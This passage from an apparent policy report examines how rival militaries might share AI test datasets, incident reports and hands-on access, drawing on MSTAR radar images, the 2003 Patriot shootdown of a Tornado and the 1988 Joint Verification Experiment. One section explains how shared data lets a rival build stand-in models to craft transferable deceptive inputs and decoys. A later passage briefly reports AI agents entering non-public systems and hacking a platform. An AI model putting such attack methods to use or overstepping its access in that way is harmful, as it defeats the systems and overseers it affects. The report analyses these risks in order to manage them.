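A dataset can show where a model will probably fail, even without any test results. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested this with the Chinese images, which show vehicles from four depression angles (how steeply the radar points down). Shaya trained networks on images from some of the angles and tested them on the others, keeping the total number of training images constant. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

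An enemy that knows the viewing angles in an army's training images could guess the limits of the army's drone. For example, networks trained on images at 15 and 30 degrees were right 82% of the time at those angles but only 30% of the time at 60 degrees. The guess could be wrong, because the army may have other images it did not share, and a different model may perform better at new angles.

Missing vehicle types in a dataset can also show an enemy which of its vehicles the drone will probably misreport. Shaya also trained a network on images that included the test angle for most vehicles but not for a few. With a 45-degree gap between training and test angles, the network identified those few vehicles 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had images at the test angle. It mostly mistook them for vehicles that had such images.

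### Building a stand-in for the sender's model

A rival could use the data to train a stand-in for the sender's model. Without access to the sender's drone, it could then use the stand-in to develop deceptive inputs, which are altered so that a model misreads them. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of such attacks, uses the term *transferability* for the ability of inputs made on a stand-in to fool the real target.

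Attacks are more likely to transfer between systems trained on similar data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 60 programs that detect faked images, using each in turn as a stand-in for each of the others. Images made to fool one detector fooled another more often when the two shared a basic design or training data, though which of these mattered more depended on the method of attack. Hiding a detector's design and data did not make it safe, because some attacks also worked between less similar detectors. A detector that resisted attacks developed on one stand-in could still be vulnerable to attacks developed on another.

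It is hard to predict which stand-in models will work. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that a stand-in's own resistance to attack did not predict how well deceptive images made on it would fool other models. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated attacks on radar recognisers and found that attacks made on one small stand-in transferred well to other models, while those made on most other stand-ins transferred less well.

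These findings come from deepfake detectors, ordinary image classifiers and simulated radar scenes, not from weapons in service. Changing a digital file is also easier than making a disguise that works on a moving vehicle in the rain. The laboratory figures may themselves be too high. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that a common test, which uses an undefended stand-in model, can overestimate how well attacks transfer.

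Sharing data increases a risk that already exists. Suppose an enemy's best disguise fools the drone 20% of the time if the enemy's engineers have to guess what the training data looked like, and 45% of the time if they have the actual data. Sharing the data therefore adds 25 percentage points. The sender can probably reduce this increase by sharing only images that its developers never used for training.

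### The MSTAR radar images

The United States has already published a military dataset that researchers around the world use. In the late 1990s, the Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released radar images from a programme called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). According to *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, the public set has 17,096 small images of ten types of vehicle and a reference object, plus 100 wider background scenes. A Sandia radar imaged the vehicles near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996.

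Each file begins with a header that records facts about the vehicle, the radar and the picture. The set identifies individual vehicles by serial number, and its documentation notes which ones had extra fuel drums, reactive armour, open hatches or turned turrets. These details let researchers test whether a model trained on one T-72 recognises another.

The government seems not to have publicly explained why it could release all this, but the choice of vehicles suggests a reason. Apart from a bulldozer, they are Soviet designs, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. Novak and colleagues show that the 1995 collection also covered American vehicles, such as the M1 tank and the M2 infantry fighting vehicle, but none of these is in the public set. The Air Force thus avoided giving away the signatures of the US Army's main vehicles, and many countries could already image Soviet vehicles of their own.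 For a later release, from flights in 2008, the Air Force chose 33 civilian vehicles, according to *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research*.

Others have been more cautious about sharing images of the same tanks. For *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR* (2019), Balleri, Aouf and colleagues at Cranfield University in Britain made radar images of scale models of a T-64, a T-72 and a BMP-1, each less than two metres long. The files are under permanent embargo "due to the nature of data". The images' level of detail may be one reason, since Liu and colleagues list their resolution as 1 centimetre, compared with 30 centimetres for MSTAR.

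MSTAR gave researchers a common benchmark. By October 2003, the Air Force had counted 150 papers that used the data, and according to Liu and colleagues, more than half of studies on recognising targets with synthetic aperture radar still rely on it. In planning the Chinese dataset, Liu and colleagues drew on MSTAR's analysis of how targets, scenes and sensors affect radar images, and followed its system for classifying military vehicles. The release therefore helped a rival's military university, but it is much harder to say whether it improved any Chinese weapon.

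The Air Force also lost track of who was using the data. In 2003 it released a package of test software built around MSTAR. Forty-one users, some of them outside the United States, had downloaded it from the Air Force's site by January 2004. Another 295 downloads came from a commercial site, and Wise and colleagues had no information about those users.

### Recognising the ground instead of the tank

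Networks now score about 99% on MSTAR's standard test, partly by recognizing the ground around the vehicles. According to Shaya, researchers led by Schumacher showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods exploited this background. The training and test images of a vehicle often showed the same ground, so a model could learn the ground instead of the vehicle.

Shaya repeated the check with a modern network, blanking out the centre of every image and training the network on the remaining 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces part of the problem to the relative brightness of vehicle and ground, which followed similar patterns in the training and test images.

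Newer data did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues collected images in five kinds of scene partly to avoid MSTAR's weakness. On their standard test, Shaya's network was still right 63.3% of the time with the vehicle removed, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Its accuracy on complete images fell from 96.8% in familiar scenes to 22.8% in scenes that were not in the training data. Showing the network only the vehicle raised its accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of its errors.

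A high score on a shared dataset should therefore not reassure a rival much. Shaya recommends also reporting the gap in viewing angle and two more scores, one with only the background visible and one with only the vehicle visible. The background score would be particularly suitable for rivals to exchange, because it can expose a bad test without revealing any vehicle's signature. The angle gap is riskier to report because it describes part of the operating envelope.

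The drop in performance on new scenes also limits how much work a shared dataset can save. Suppose collecting and labelling pictures takes half of an army's four-month winter trials. Avoiding that work would save more than the one-third needed to persuade even an army that is certain its rival skips tests. But if the pictures come from the sender's camera and snowfields, the receiver still has to collect many of its own, and the saving could easily fall below one-third.

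### What each protective measure costs

A sender has several ways to make data safer to share, and each one makes the data less useful for testing.

| Measure | What it protects | What a rival could still learn | What testers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing old data | Current vehicles and sensors | Collection and labelling methods still in use | Evidence about current equipment |
| Sharing synthetic data | Real pictures, places and units | Real measurements built into the simulation | Dirt, damage, clutter and other details of real scenes |
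| Removing metadata | Test sites, times and sensor settings | Signatures, and sometimes the place from the picture itself | The ability to sort errors by angle, distance or weather |
| Running held-out tests for the rival | The test images and their labels | Anything the scores reveal | A close look at individual errors |

Old data works well for practising a method, as MSTAR shows. But fairly small changes to a vehicle can affect recognition, as the T-72 with fuel drums illustrates, so results on a tank from 1995 are weak evidence of how well a system would recognise one with new armour.

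Synthetic data has a more awkward trade-off, because making it more realistic makes it more useful but can also make it more sensitive to share. American researchers made synthetic versions of MSTAR images for a dataset called SAMPLE. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset for SAR* explains that they adjusted the computer models to match the positions of hatches and equipment on the real vehicles because the radar's wavelength is only about 3 centimetres. The simulated ground was flat and empty, and the vehicles had no dents or dirt. A network trained only on the synthetic images did much worse on real ones. Even so, the researchers could release only part of the dataset to the public.

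*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reviews other attempts to train recognisers with synthetic radar images. Accuracy on real images ranged from 55% to almost 95%, and the best results came from refining the images or combining several training techniques. The range shows that an army would have to check synthetic images against real ones. It doesn't show how much a given army would lose by testing on synthetic images, because the studies used different data and methods.

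Realistic synthetic data can also leak sensitive information. In *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, Bray and Erteza (2021) of Sandia presented a recogniser for 34 military vehicles that can be trained without real images, using only computer models of the vehicles and software that simulates their radar echoes. A rival that receives an accurate computer model of a tank could therefore use it to train a recogniser, much as it would use pictures. Bray and Erteza note that the list of 34 vehicles was compiled so that it could stay unclassified, which suggests that even a list of names can be sensitive.

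Removing metadata takes little effort, but it prevents some of the most useful checks. Shaya could measure the effect of viewing angle only because every Chinese image came with its angle. Removing only some of the metadata may be enough. For the drone, the sender could delete coordinates and dates but keep broad categories such as "steep angle" and "light snow". The sender would also have to check the pictures themselves, because a recognisable church tower reveals the location even without coordinates.

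Held-out tests protect the images best. The Pentagon commissioned guidelines for such tests in 2000, for its own developers. *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* (Merle, Reynolds and colleagues, 2002) describes a scheme in which developers receive training data and some test data to check their own work. The government keeps a separate part of the data and uses it to assess their systems.

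Between rivals, this arrangement would require the receiver to give its model to the sender, which may be worse than sharing the pictures. The sender could also misreport the score, and it would have to limit the number of attempts, since the receiver could learn about the hidden images by changing its model slightly and watching the score. A neutral laboratory or cryptographic methods for testing on hidden data might solve some of these problems. Without them, two rivals could adapt the Pentagon's scheme by sharing old images for practice and keeping current ones to test their own systems. They would then measure errors in the same way, but each would still have to trust the other's reported results.

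### A 2023 proposal to share datasets

In 2023, a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed dataset sharing as a confidence-building measure. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) focuses on general-purpose commercial models and on *refusals*, cases where a model should decline to answer because the answer could be dangerous. Laboratories would share collections of such cases, for example about chemical or biological weapons, and use them to check each other's safeguards against a common standard. Small laboratories that cannot afford many outside experts would benefit most.

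The proposal limits sharing to information that laboratories can legally exchange. American arms export rules cover technical information as well as weapons, so many laboratories test their models only on uncontrolled material. Shoker and colleagues argue for trying the idea soon, while the datasets can consist of facts that are public but hard to find. Sharing will become riskier if future models discover dangerous compounds themselves.

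Some participants went further and suggested rewarding states that accept monitoring. These states would first get access to test and evaluation facilities, then to data, and then to subsidies for startups' test facilities. But Shoker and colleagues doubt that data would be enough of an incentive for the United States and China, which already have plenty of it.

The drone does not answer or refuse questions, but a similar dataset could be made for it. Two armies could exchange pictures of ambulances, buses and tractors in snow that neither drone should report as a tank. This would expose no military signatures, and it would address the error that matters most on a road full of refugees. It would still cause the leakage that comes with any cut in false alarms. The sender should also leave out its own drone's results, since a list of the buses its drone mistook for tanks would help an enemy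 design decoys.

No government appears to have exchanged a dataset of this kind with a rival since 2023, and neither the exchange that Bessent predicted nor the 22 Track 2 practices called for governments to do so. The closest thing to an exchange came through ordinary publishing. Liu and colleagues put their images of civilian vehicles online, and Shaya, who works in Arizona, used them to show that the new benchmark shares an old flaw of the American one. Shaya has published the code, so the Chinese team can check the result.

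## Failure and incident reports

Suppose the sender's drone mistakes a rival's fuel lorries for tanks crossing the border, and artillery fires on them. The sender could tell the rival about this in three separate messages.

The sender would issue an urgent notice within minutes or hours, saying that the strike was a mistake and that the firing has stopped. The notice would reveal only that something went wrong. It is meant to prevent retaliation, so it is of little use once the rival has fired back.

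Perhaps several months later, the sender would explain that the model had confused lorries under snow-covered tarpaulins with tanks. The rival could then test its own drones for the same fault. It could also park old lorries under white tarpaulins as decoys to make the sender waste shells.

The technical record consists of the drone's video, the model version, its confidence scores and the operator's log. Engineers need it to reproduce the failure and check whether the account is true, but they could also use it to work out how to cause the failure again. Only this record clearly belongs with level 5 data, and a one-line notice reveals less than most policy documents.

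The notice is also the easiest message to fake, because a state that fired deliberately could send the same one. The technical record would be much better evidence, but few armies would release it during a crisis. The sender could instead weaken its own forces in a way the rival can see, such as by grounding every drone of that type.

### How a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, unlike the drone's learned model, but the battery's crew also had to decide quickly whether to trust a machine's label.

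The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) presents the British inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar signals) flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically (identification friend or foe, or IFF) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

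The inquiry found eight contributory factors:

- **Classification criteria.** The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado matched it.
- **Doctrine and training.** The Army had trained crews to react fast and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have changed its label.
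- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- **Missing codes.** The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the IFF queries that all coalition aircraft could answer.
- **The Tornado's own IFF.** It had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
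- **Rules of engagement.** They were too weak to stop a crew firing on a friendly aircraft with the wrong label.
- **Routes.** Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.
- **Instructions.** The guidance for aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading.

According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power think tank, the American investigation board also concluded that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for anti-radiation missiles and that the IFF had probably not been working. The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war and published a short summary of a classified report. It found that a main IFF mode had performed very poorly, which was "not exactly a surprise" after many training exercises with the same result. It also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, in which Patriot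 units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

This is the same problem as the refugee road in the drone example. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

Exchanging technical records was slow even between allies. The Ministry of Defence praised the US Army's help, but the ministry's inquiry took 12 months against a target of 14 weeks. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* attributes this partly to Britain's trouble getting American technical data in a format its systems could read. Six days after the first incident, a US aircraft attacked a British vehicle. The American report on that attack was secret, and Britain's attempts to get it declassified contributed to a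 20-month delay in publishing its own findings.

### Four versions of the Patriot report

The United States could have told a rival about the Tornado in any of four ways. The wording here is invented, but the facts come from the inquiries.

| Version | What the rival receives | What it could use against the sender | What its own testers could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | "One of our batteries in Kuwait shot down a British aircraft by mistake. We are investigating." | Commanders may now restrict the batteries | Almost nothing |
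| Generalised cause | "Our software took an aircraft for a missile because its criteria were too broad. The aircraft's IFF had also failed." | The software can confuse aircraft with missiles | An idea for a test: fly friendly aircraft with their IFF switched off |
| Detailed account | All eight factors | A newly arrived battery may be cut off from the others, with a crew that trusts the screen and fires quickly | A checklist for software, training, radios, codes and routes |
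| Full data | Radar tracks, exact criteria, IFF records and software version | Which flight paths the software labels as missiles and which it doesn't | A way to replay the engagement and check the stated cause |

Britain published something close to the generalised cause and the detailed account on the same day in May 2004. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, gave Parliament a short statement that named the main factors, and placed the longer summary in its library. Neither document contains the numbers in the software's criteria. *The Cove*, an Australian Army website, goes slightly further and lists the features the software reportedly analysed: speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and whether the aircraft was flying in a pair. An enemy would still need the limits for each feature before it could plan a missile's approach so that the software labelled the missile an aircraft, or build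 cheap decoys that drew expensive interceptors.

A rival that wants to avoid the same accident gets most of the benefit from the detailed account. Its own air defence software uses different criteria, so Patriot's exact limits would do little to help fix it. Full data mainly adds proof that the account is honest, but it also creates most of the sender's exposure. The sender should therefore usually stop at the detailed account, or at the generalised cause if it has not yet fixed the faults.

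This works less well for learned systems. The British investigators could compare the Tornado's flight with written criteria and see why it matched. The developers of the drone's model may only suspect that the tarpaulins caused the failure, and the rival would need the images to test that suspicion. If the cause was something else, such as the angle of the sun, even an honest account could lead the rival's testers to look for the wrong fault.

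Governments often disclose only that an incident happened, at least at first. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s. Both governments acknowledged friendly fire but gave no cause while they investigated, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). Within days, press reports disagreed about whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery had fired.

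### What a rival can do with a report

The most obvious danger is that the rival exploits the weakness, but the sender's reaction to a failure can be even more useful to an enemy. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting the launchers on standby, so that they could take a second look before firing. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's later study of how Patriot crews could avoid such accidents. When radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, an officer ordered the launchers back to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

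The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, so Hawley thinks the order removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. An enemy that knew about the order would have known when to attack. Any sender that grounds its drones to prove that a strike was accidental has the same problem, because the rival also learns that nobody is watching the border.

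A rival could also copy the fix. The Army now teaches Patriot crews to question the system's labels, and a rival that did the same would shoot down fewer friendly aircraft and waste fewer missiles. That is capability leakage, but the sender may still want the rival to adopt the fix if the sender's own airliners and patrol aircraft fly within the rival's range.

The harm from publicity is mostly political. A rival could quote the report to the sender's allies, whose pilots have to fly near the batteries. Officials who see this happen will probably write vaguer reports next time. The sender can limit the damage by sharing only what it plans to publish anyway, as Britain did with its summary.

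Finally, the rival may not believe the report. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recalls that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. In June, an American envoy went to Beijing to explain that planners had used a poor method to locate their target and that their databases had the embassy in the wrong place. China rejected the explanation, even though the Americans had provided both a notice and an account of the cause.

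A government can also combine these responses, for example by calling a report a lie in public while its engineers study it.

### Generalising, pooling and waiting

The sender can reveal less by describing the cause more generally. "Our model confuses some civilian vehicles with tanks in snow" leaves out the tarpaulins but still gives the rival something to test. If the description is too general, such as "models can fail in bad weather", the warning only repeats what every tester already knows.

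An army can also pool its incident reports so that readers cannot tell which system failed. It might say that in 9 of 40 incidents over five years, a crew approved a wrong label in under five seconds. Pooling doesn't work well when only two armies combine their reports, because each knows that any failure it didn't have was the other's. An outside body could combine reports from more states.

The sender can also wait to share until it has repaired the fault. In the earlier invented example, sharing the log of missed tanks was worth $200 million in avoided accidents over five years, or about $3.3 million a month if the benefit builds up evenly. Fixing the faults first cut the cost of exposure by $90 million, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the repair takes less than 27 months. This applies only to the account and the technical record, since an urgent notice is useless if it arrives after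 the repair.

Software companies already use a version of this approach, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a security flaw tells the company privately and gives it a fixed period to repair it before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. The company gets time to write a fix, its customers can install it, and the deadline stops the company from ignoring the problem.

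A 90-day deadline would be far too short for many weapons. Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootdowns, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". The Army added oversight and changed its training, but by 2017 similar incidents were still occurring in tests of software upgrades. Hawley blames short training and personnel rules that move operators on before they become proficient, problems that no software update can fix. In 2005, the Defense Science Board expected the Army's move from Patriot to a successor to take until about 2015. If the United States had waited for full repairs before sharing anything, the rival's testers would have benefited more than a decade late.

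Coordinated disclosure also depends on telling the party that can fix a flaw before anyone who might exploit it. With weapons, the rival receiving the report is the likely attacker. A rival that finds a flaw in the sender's drone has no reason to report it, and nobody can credibly threaten an army with publication after 90 days.

The method fits better when two armies use the same commercial model or open-source package. If Chinese testers found a flaw in an image library that American drones also used, they could report it to the library's maintainers, and both armies could install the fix. Even then, each government would be tempted to keep the flaw secret so its own spies could use it.

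### Three earlier notification agreements

States have made several agreements to tell each other about dangerous incidents. Three of them show how much such agreements depend on what must be reported and who delivers the message.

| Agreement | What triggers a message | What the sender reports | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war | That the incident has happened | The hotline, for urgent messages |
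| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Collisions and other incidents between the two navies' ships and aircraft | Appropriate information about the incident | Naval attachés, with a yearly meeting |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A release of radiation that may cross a border and endanger people in another state | Time, place and nature at once, then the cause and measurements as they become known | Directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

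There is almost no public record of accident notices under the 1971 agreement. Neither country has had an accidental nuclear explosion, so the main event that would require a notice has never occurred. In October 1986, a fire broke out on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda, and Mikhail Gorbachev informed Ronald Reagan within about a day. It is unclear whether either side regarded the message as a notice under the agreement.

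The two navies used the Incidents at Sea Agreement far more. It barred captains from, for example, simulating attacks by aiming guns at the other side's ships. Naval officers reviewed the past year's incidents at annual meetings, which continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American officials credited the agreement with making serious incidents rarer, although it couldn't prevent deliberate ones, such as when Soviet ships rammed two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988. The navies also had an easier subject than AI testers would have, because they could discuss what ships had done in plain view without sharing secret data.

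The 1986 convention followed the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet government acknowledged only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. The convention is the closest of the three to a full reporting system, because it covers the cause of an accident as well as the first notice. Reporting nuclear weapons accidents is voluntary, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do it. Japan began reporting to the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident in 2011. But when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in 2017, no state admitted to an accident. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, and Russia denied that its plant there was the source.

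Outsiders can detect radiation from a nuclear accident that a state has failed to report. A drone that marks the wrong vehicle leaves no such trace unless someone fires at the vehicle, so states could hide most military AI failures. A notification agreement would therefore mainly cover failures that a rival has already seen or suffered.

### The US–China AI incident channel of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal covered AI incidents that could threaten national security, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. It did not include chip export controls, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

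Within a week, both governments had announced the channel. But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The channel is therefore based on a sentence in each government's summary of the visit, whereas the older arrangements had treaty texts with defined triggers. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House uses SI as its name for AI, so the two terms may mean the same thing. But if American officials apply SI only to the most powerful models, the Chinese version covers many more systems, including the drone's.

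EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the two countries were still developing the channel by mid-November. On 17 November, EconoTimes found nothing public about who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do after receiving one. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and an agreed way to respond, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

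Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how hard it is to define what should trigger a report. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Both incidents were serious and involved an American company's models, but neither was an attack on China, so a rule limited to incidents that affect the other country might exclude them. A rule covering any loss of control would include them, but it would also require the United States to tell China about embarrassing failures that China could not otherwise have learned about.

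Staffing matters because a message has to reach the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket. It had told Russia weeks beforehand, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. With AI, sending the message is also a problem, because companies run most of the models and may learn of an incident long before their government does. Lim and Kok identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the plan.

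Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua fellow who advised against rushing into military dialogue, is more positive about this channel. He told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises, and that the two sides would only need to recognise shared vulnerabilities, not trust each other first. He suggested named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani of RSIS agreed that the channel would be easy to set up, but questioned whether the governments would use it effectively. The two governments' record gives some reason for doubt. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

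The public statements describe the channel only as a way to send urgent notices. Experts in unofficial talks have discussed investigation standards that could form a basis for later explaining what caused an incident, but neither government has proposed adding them.

It is also unclear whether a military accident would go through this channel. At the same summit, the two countries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Huizhong Wu's Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and the Chinese statement gave few details. If the sender's drone caused a strike on fuel lorries, the defence ministries might leave it to the new channel as an AI incident, while the officials running that channel left it to the armed forces. The governments could prevent this by agreeing to send the first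 notice through both channels.

Neither government has reported using the AI channel so far.

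## Hands-on access to systems and tests

A rival that doubts a test score or an incident report may want to see the system for itself. Hands-on access (level 6) ranges from watching a short flight to studying the model's weights.

| Grade of access | With the drone | What it can prove | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a demonstration | Visitors see it find three tanks in a snowy field | It can do this at least once, in conditions the host chose | Its speed, height and appearance |
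| Observing a real test | Visitors attend a day of winter trials | The army runs such trials and records errors | How the army tests, and any failures that day |
| Choosing the test cases | Visitors pick the conditions or bring images, and the host runs the test | It works in conditions the host did not pick | Whether it copes with the cases the visitors care about |
| Querying the system | Visitors submit images and see each answer | How it handles whatever they try | Its weak points and, after enough queries, much of its behaviour |
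| Inspecting the model | Visitors study the weights and code | Exactly which model the host showed them | Nearly everything, for good |

Letting the visitors choose the test conditions strengthens the evidence most. Suppose the drone fails in a tenth of its 1,440 combinations of conditions. A host that knows where it fails can leave all of those combinations out of a demonstration. If the visitors draw 30 combinations at random, there is a 96% chance that the drone will fail in at least one of them.

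Inspecting the model is burdensome and gives only limited evidence of how it will perform. Nobody can tell from the weights whether a drone recognises tanks in snow, so the visitors would still have to run tests.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they had signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it, and in the 1980s the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

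American analysts estimated Soviet yields from tremors recorded abroad. By official figures, their estimate for a 150-kiloton explosion could fall anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) attributes the accusations that Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit to a poor correction for geology. The rock under Nevada weakens tremors more than the rock under the Soviet sites, so a Soviet explosion looks bigger than an American one of the same size. The analysts corrected for only about half of this difference.

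The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site, using a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder measures how fast it shortens. The speed depends on the size of the explosion. The Soviet government preferred seismology and would accept inspectors only if their instruments revealed nothing about the bomb's design.

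In December 1987, the two leaders agreed to try the rival methods at both sites. The Soviet Union had suggested that each country explode its own bomb at the other's site, so that the visitors would know its approximate yield from the design. Instead, each host supplied the bomb, which left the visitors without an independent figure for the yield. The two sides agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield, according to Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*.

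### What the visitors brought and what the hosts hid

The Soviet team in Nevada had 45 people, a camp of trailers and its own measuring equipment. The Americans flew 59 tonnes of CORRTEX equipment and an 11-ton container of recording instruments to the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, according to captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. They also used their own drilling rig there. In June 1988, each country gave the other the yields of five past tests, with seismic and geological data.

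The cables posed the most serious risk to secrets. They pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse as well as the shock wave, and a detailed analysis of the pulse would reveal the bomb's design and how well it worked. Lamb reports that American engineers built the CORRTEX recorder so that it did not capture this information.

Other precautions were simpler. Americans could enter the Soviet camp in Nevada only by invitation, and signs near the cables warned that guards could use deadly force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Each host could search the visitors' belongings. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. US officials called it a misunderstanding, but the three did not go back. Troy Wade, a senior American official at the time, said in the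 Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that both delegations included intelligence agents.

### An apparent American violation

The Nevada bomb exploded on 17 August 1988, about 616 metres underground. Its planned yield was about 140 kilotons, but CORRTEX measured around 155 to 163, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the Americans' preferred method had registered an American violation, while Soviet seismologists had measured 140. The State Department insisted that the test had stayed within the limit.

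Lamb calculated that if the true yield was 140 kilotons and CORRTEX was as accurate as the US government said, the chance of two readings that high was about 1 in 300. Either the bomb was bigger than planned or the method was less accurate than claimed. An error of only one metre in the distance between bomb and cable can shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

The Soviet explosion followed in September. Van der Vink and Paine write that the American government refused to release the explosion's yield, even though the Soviet Union had given permission.

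### How the experiment changed the treaty

In December 1988, the White House said the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The two countries then negotiated a protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) that let each measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and inspect the site if it was above 35.

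The protocol also set rules for protecting secrets. The host supplied a filter, of a type both sides had approved, for every cable between the visitors' sensors and their recorder. The filter blocked any signal unrelated to the yield. Both sides could test it, but neither could touch it unless the other was watching, and the host alone controlled it once everyone had left the area. Both countries sealed the recording huts whenever the visitors were away. If the visitors wanted a photograph, one of the host's staff took it and the visitors decided whether it was good enough.

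The filter is an information barrier, meaning equipment or a procedure that lets an inspector see the answer to an agreed question but not the secret data behind it.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with leading to ratification. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, but the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American inspectors never used the new rights at a Soviet test.

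Van der Vink and Paine doubt that the United States needed CORRTEX. They argue that seismology would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX once each side had data from the other's test sites, and that officials who opposed a complete test ban used the dispute to delay one. The Nevada readings support their claim about accuracy. But the experiment helped provide the missing test-site data, which each country could use to interpret tremors from the other's past and future tests. It also introduced the two countries' weapons scientists to each other. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and later signed the warhead safety agreement, considered this personal contact the main result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

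### Why a drone is harder to verify than an explosion

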